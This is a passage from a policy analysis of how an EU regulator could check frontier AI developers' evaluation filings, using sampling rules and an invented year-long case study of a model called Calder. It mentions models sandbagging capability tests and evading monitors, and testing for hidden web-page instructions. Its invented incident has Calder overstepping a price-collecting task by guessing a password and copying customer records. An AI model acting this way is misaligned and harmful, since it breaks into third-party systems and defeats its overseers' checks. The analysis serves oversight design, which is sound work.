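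These rules tighten inspection faster than they relax it. A supplier can lose reduced inspection after a single bad batch and needs ten or more good ones to regain it. The rules are public, so a supplier knows the consequences of its mistakes in advance. When the buyer stops inspecting, it also stops accepting the goods until the supplier has fixed the problem.

The 1999 edition of the standard can cover "data or records" and administrative procedures as well as factory goods (ISO 1999). But it is meant mainly for a continuing series of batches long enough for the switching rules to work, and AI developers don't release models often enough to provide one.

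### What counts as a pass

If a regulator applied switching rules to AI, it would first have to define what counts as a pass or a fail. It should judge the filing rather than the model's scores. If low scores on dangerous abilities earned lighter checks, developers would have a reason to run weak tests, and a company that reported an alarming result would face more inspection than one that had missed it.

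A filing could pass if it meets four conditions:

1. Every evaluation in the register has a result or a written explanation.
2. The regulator's own grading of a random sample agrees with the developer's, within an agreed margin.
3. The developer tested the snapshot named in the report.
4. The regulator finds no severe transcript that the developer should have sent.

A typing error should not count as a failure, and neither should most mistakes that the developer finds and reports itself.

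A pass shows only that the regulator found nothing wrong. If the regulator reads just five transcripts per evaluation, nearly every filing will pass, and the developer will earn a good record without having shown much. The regulator should count a pass towards lighter checks only if the check was thorough enough to catch a serious fault.

### Why a few releases make a thin record

A developer that releases four models a year would need two and a half years to collect ten passes, and even those would be weak evidence that its filings are sound. If one in ten of its filings contained a serious fault, and the regulator caught every one, the developer would have about a 35% chance of passing ten times in a row. After four clean filings, its true fault rate could still be as high as just over 50%, at the 95% confidence level.

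The same staff prepare all the evaluation records in a report, with the same software and under the same deadline, so one wrong setting could spoil all of them. This makes 40 good records from one release much weaker evidence than 40 from different releases. The regulator therefore has reason to count releases instead of records, even though counting records would produce ten passes within a single report.

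The regulator should tighten its checks quickly and relax them very little. After one serious fault, it could check twice as many records at the developer's next two releases. After several clean filings over at least two years, it could halve its random checks on routine tests. It would still check tests for severe risks in full, whatever the developer's record.

The AI Office does not approve models, so it cannot reject one as a factory buyer rejects a batch. If a developer keeps failing checks, the office could stop relying on the developer's own results, repeat the main tests itself and, if necessary, restrict the model.

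### Why a good record may not carry over

A developer's record with weaker models is weak evidence of how well its methods will work on stronger ones. Monitors that catch a weaker model may miss one that hides its actions better, and a capability test stops working if the model learns to underperform on purpose. Some past success may also be due more to the models' limited abilities than to the developer, as METR's reviewers thought was the case with Anthropic.

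The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) has a useful restriction for this problem. It lets some aircraft design companies certify certain major changes themselves, but only if the changes are "of a limited novelty" and the company has already performed well on similar changes while the regulator, EASA, was involved. A good record on new cabin layouts does not entitle a company to approve a new kind of flight control.

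An AI regulator could limit the reward in the same way. A developer with good filings on small updates to a model would get lighter checks on further small updates to that model. When the developer releases a more capable model or adopts a new training method, the regulator would return to normal checks on the affected risks.

A company that has always kept its register complete and labelled its snapshots correctly will probably continue to do so, since this depends on its staff and systems. The regulator could keep one record of how carefully a company does its paperwork and another of how well it judges what the tests show. A good paperwork record would then justify relaxing only the paperwork checks.

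### Who does the checking

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers but few staff. Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have technical staff and can handle classified information about weapons. Private evaluators can add capacity, but many depend on developers for access or income.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a larger role for CAISI, which would have to evaluate advanced models before release. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's staff and tools could keep up. If the agency were understaffed, developers could release models before it had finished evaluating them. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days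 later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

Khan also questions OpenAI's plan for annual private audits, which would check whether a company follows its own safety framework but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Khan suggests that developers file a confidential unredacted version with a regulator, as signatories to the EU Code already do, and that someone rule on disputed redactions. Because there are only about five leading American developers, Khan thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. That seems right for the most dangerous tests, though governments would have to compete with the developers for experts.

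Outside evaluators can't check much without time and access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's answers and minimal information about it | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
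| 2 | Some internal data, such as the probability of each token, and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | Full access, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the Code's three standards for "appropriate" access, which the Code does not spell out. Deeper access raises the risk of leaks and takes up staff time at the developer, but they think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, could deal with most of these problems. Like EASA's method, the scheme applies closer scrutiny to bigger changes. It would work better if the regulator, rather than the developer, decided how big a change was.

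The AI Office also presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would earn points for their qualifications and for their independence, including freedom from the developer's financial, managerial or operational influence. A public score would make it harder for a developer to hire a weak or friendly evaluator unnoticed.

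On November 27 the office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on *embedded evaluations*, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company for a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves the main questions open, including who should grade these evaluators, what they should see, what they may publish and how long a company may delay publication. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods. Rotation would be especially useful because evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may begin to adopt the company's views.

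These plans partly meet the demands of the November open letter to EU leaders. Uuk says the groups behind the letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing as well as evaluation results. Computing figures often decide which rules apply, so a developer that understated them could keep a model outside California's law and never have to publish an assessment.

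A small staff could read the filings. Suppose 15 companies each released four models a year, and the regulator checked eight evaluation records per release and read 300 transcripts from each record. At five minutes per transcript, the reading would take 12,000 hours a year, or about six full-time readers. Repeating tests would cost much more because it takes engineers, computing and specialists in fields such as virology. The AI Office would probably have to share that work with the government institutes.

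## One invented model followed from release through its first year

The model Calder, its developer, and all scores and dates in this example are invented. The developer releases Calder in the EU on January 12, 2027, with 40 evaluations in its register. The example follows the EU Code, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Where the Code has no rule, the example uses the register, change log and triggers proposed in earlier sections.

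### Sorting the 40 evaluations

The regulator applies the sorting criteria and puts 16 evaluations in the always-reported group and 24 in the routine group.

| Evaluations | Number | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 4 | Always reported in full | Severe harm; one score is close to its warning line |
| Cyberattack | 3 | Always reported in full | Severe harm; results depend on tools and instructions |
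| Loss of control | 4 | Always reported in full | Severe harm; runs are hard to repeat |
| Manipulation | 2 | Always reported in full | Severe harm if widespread; new methods |
| Resistance to misuse | 2 | Always reported in full | The release decision rested on the safeguards |
| Answers to people in a mental health crisis | 1 | Always reported in full | A wrong answer could contribute to a death |
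| Everyday facts | 6 | Results listed, records sampled | Mild harm; easy to rerun |
| Ordinary coding and maths | 6 | Results listed, records sampled | Little direct harm; easy to rerun |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4 | Results listed, records sampled | A nuisance, and common enough for a sample to measure |
| Quality in different languages | 4 | Results listed, records sampled | Mild harm; easy to rerun |
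| Tone, formatting and swearing | 4 | Results listed, records sampled | Mild harm; easy to rerun |

The developer had classed the mental health test as routine, and the regulator moved it.

For each of the 16, the developer sends the result, method, settings and every transcript that its monitor flagged. The regulator also picks 300 other transcripts at random and reads the biological ones on the developer's premises. For each of the 24, the developer sends the result, the snapshot and a short description of the method, and keeps the rest.

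### Inspecting six of the 24

The regulator picks six of the 24 routine records at random and reads 300 transcripts from each. Suppose the developer has misreported two of the 24. The chance that both are among the 18 records the regulator doesn't open is 18/24 × 17/23, or 55%, so the regulator has a 45% chance of catching at least one.

If it inspected 12, the probability of missing both would be 12/24 × 11/23, or 24%, and the chance of catching at least one would rise to 76%. Reading the six extra records would take another 150 hours, about a month's work for one person. It would need to inspect 19 to pass 95%. Inspecting six is a reasonable start for tests where an error is unlikely to hide a serious danger.

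### A wrong figure for refusals

In one of the six records, the developer says Calder refused 3% of 2,000 harmless questions. The regulator's reader finds 27 refusals in 300 transcripts, or 9%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of finding that many would be less than one in a million.

The run log shows that the developer's staff had copied the score from a snapshot two weeks older than the released one. Calder had more training in refusing requests between the two snapshots. This looks like an honest mistake, but the filing fails the condition that the developer tested the snapshot named in its report.

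The regulator then compares the snapshot identifiers in all 40 records with the run log, which takes an afternoon. It finds the same mistake in one language test that was not among the six it had drawn, and in none of the 16 tests for serious harm. The developer reruns both tests on the right snapshot and sends corrected results within 14 days, including a refusal rate of 8.8%.

Under the switching rules, the regulator will now inspect 12 routine records instead of six at each of the developer's next two full filings (those for which the developer reruns every test).

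### February: a new safety classifier

On February 23 the developer adds a classifier, a small separate model that blocks requests for help with hacking. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as a component change, which the developer must log and disclose. The developer would need to file a new report only if the classifier shifted test scores beyond an agreed margin or weakened the argument that Calder's risks are acceptable.

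The Code expects signatories to test safeguards against people who try to get around them, so the developer reruns the two tests of resistance to misuse and the four on harmless requests before switching the classifier on. The classifier makes misuse harder and raises refusals of harmless questions from 8.8% to 9.6%. That rise is within the agreed margin of 2 points, so the developer does not have to send a new report.

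If nobody had corrected the January figure, refusals would have appeared to triple, and the developer would have spent time investigating a classifier that had barely affected refusals. An inflated starting score would be a worse mistake in a test of dangerous abilities, because it could hide a real increase.

The developer lists the classifier in its quarterly summary, due on April 12. It keeps the six new records, the classifier's version number and its written reason for not filing a report.

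### April: web access

Starting April 20, the developer wants to let Calder read web pages. The Code gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can require an updated Model Report, so adding web access meets a trigger for an update.

The developer reruns 14 of the 16 always-reported tests with web access switched on. It skips the two manipulation tests because Calder can read pages but not post on them. It also reruns the six tests of everyday facts, since the answers may now come from websites, and registers a new test of whether instructions hidden in a web page can take control of the model. It keeps the January results for the other 20 tests because the Code does not require signatories to repeat work that is still valid.

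The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests, so the developer has to start in mid-March. It finishes the assessment and the updated report on April 19. Under the Code, it could launch the next day and send the report as late as April 26. The stricter rule proposed earlier requires the report before launch, so the developer sends it on April 19 with a changelog, the 21 new results and all flagged transcripts, and keeps the other transcripts.

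### June: more computing per answer

In June the developer plans to let Calder use up to four times as much computing power on each answer. The model's weights stay the same, but the Code also lists this as an example of a change that can require an update.

The developer runs all 17 always-reported tests at the new setting. On a test of solving problems in biological experiments, Calder's score rises from 44% to 53%, past the warning line of 50%. Under the Code, the developer cannot go ahead until it judges the risks acceptable. It decides to offer the new setting only to organisations it has vetted, a safeguard the Code suggests.

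The developer sends the AI Office the updated report before the delayed launch on June 15, with the new score, the flagged transcripts and its reasons for considering vetting sufficient. This gives the AI Office the evidence to challenge the decision. The developer keeps the other transcripts.

### August: further training

The developer trains Calder further with a new kind of training signal. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the EU guidelines, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it uses. The developer therefore updates Calder's existing report instead of starting a new one.

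The new version still needs a full assessment, because the Code mentions further training and the regulator has not accepted a plan that covers the new signal. The developer reruns all 41 tests and sends the updated report before the August 24 launch. The regulator should have been expecting the new version, since signatories describe in each report how they intend to develop the model over the next six months.

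This is the developer's first full filing since the mistake in January, so the regulator inspects 12 of the 24 routine records. It finds nothing wrong. That is only moderately reassuring, because if two records had been misreported, the inspection would have had a 24% chance of missing both. The regulator will inspect 12 again at the next full filing and return to six if it finds no errors there either.

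The developer has now updated its report in April, June and August, so the Code's six-month deadline never arrives during the year.

### October: a serious incident

A customer has connected Calder to its own browser tool, which can fill in forms, and asks Calder to collect prices from another company's website. Calder reaches a login page, guesses a password and copies that company's customer records. The developer learns on October 4 that Calder was probably responsible.

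This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer must send the AI Office a first report by October 9. A reasonable suspicion that Calder caused the breach is enough to require the report. The European Commission has published a form for such reports that follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The developer can analyze the causes later, but it must record which facts it does not yet have.

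The incident also undermines the claim that Calder stays within its assigned task. The developer reruns the three cyberattack tests, the four on loss of control and the one on hidden instructions, this time with a tool that fills in forms. It adds a test with login pages and sends all nine results by October 18, within the 14 days proposed for such updates.

The developer sends another incident report by November 6. The developer resolves the incident on November 12, so the final report is due by January 11, 2028. The developer keeps the incident records for at least five years. The customer may hold the only log of what Calder did in the browser, so the developer should ask for a copy immediately.

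The developer could probably have foreseen the problem. Signatories to the Code commit to testing models with the kinds of tools they expect customers to use, and many companies connect models to browsers.

If the login page had stopped Calder, the event would have been a near miss, which has no reporting deadline of its own. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the AI Act covered the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, but may not cover future incidents.

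Prompt reporting doesn't guarantee a quick response from regulators either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December 2026, almost five months after the Hugging Face incident, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks.

### The year under three reporting rules

The table compares Calder's schedule with two rules, one requiring every full record after every change and the other requiring a report only at release.

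| Month | Calder's schedule | Report everything | Report only at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 results, with full records for 16; regulator inspects 6 of the other 24 | 40 full records | Same as Calder's schedule |
| February | Entry in the April summary | 6 full records | Nothing |
| April | Updated report with 21 new results | 21 full records | Nothing |
| June | Updated report with 17 new results | 17 full records | Nothing |
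| August | Updated report with 41 new results; regulator inspects 12 of the 24 routine records | 41 full records | Nothing |
| October | Incident reports; targeted report with 9 new results | Incident reports; 9 full records | Nothing |

On Calder's schedule, the regulator reads 300 random transcripts from each of 22 records in January and each of 29 in August. In April, June and October it reads only flagged transcripts. The random samples total 15,300 transcripts and take 1,275 hours to read, nearly two-thirds of one person's working year. If 15 developers each had one such model, the regulator would need about ten readers.

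A regulator that received reports only at release would not know that the biological score crossed its warning line in June. It would also hear nothing from the developer about the October breach.

If every evaluation produced 5,000 transcripts, the regulator would receive 670,000 over the year under the rule of reporting everything. With the same reading time spread evenly, it could read about 114 from each record. It would then have about a one-in-three chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, compared with a 5% chance if it read 300. It could read more from the important records and less from the rest, but then it would still be sampling, and it would also have to protect hundreds of thousands of sensitive transcripts.

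Calder's schedule could miss errors in routine results, as it would have in January if the regulator had drawn a different six records. It could also miss misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag when Calder starts using the web, because the regulator draws no random transcripts until August. Reading 50 random transcripts from each of the 15 tests that are always reported in April would take about 63 hours and would probably reveal any common failure.

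The regulator would not have learned about the login page before October under any of the three rules, because nobody had tested Calder with a tool that could fill in forms. Under all three, the regulator could also miss changes made by other companies. A business that trains Calder further with less than a third of the computing used to train it originally does not normally take on a provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so it could weaken the model's refusals without filing anything.
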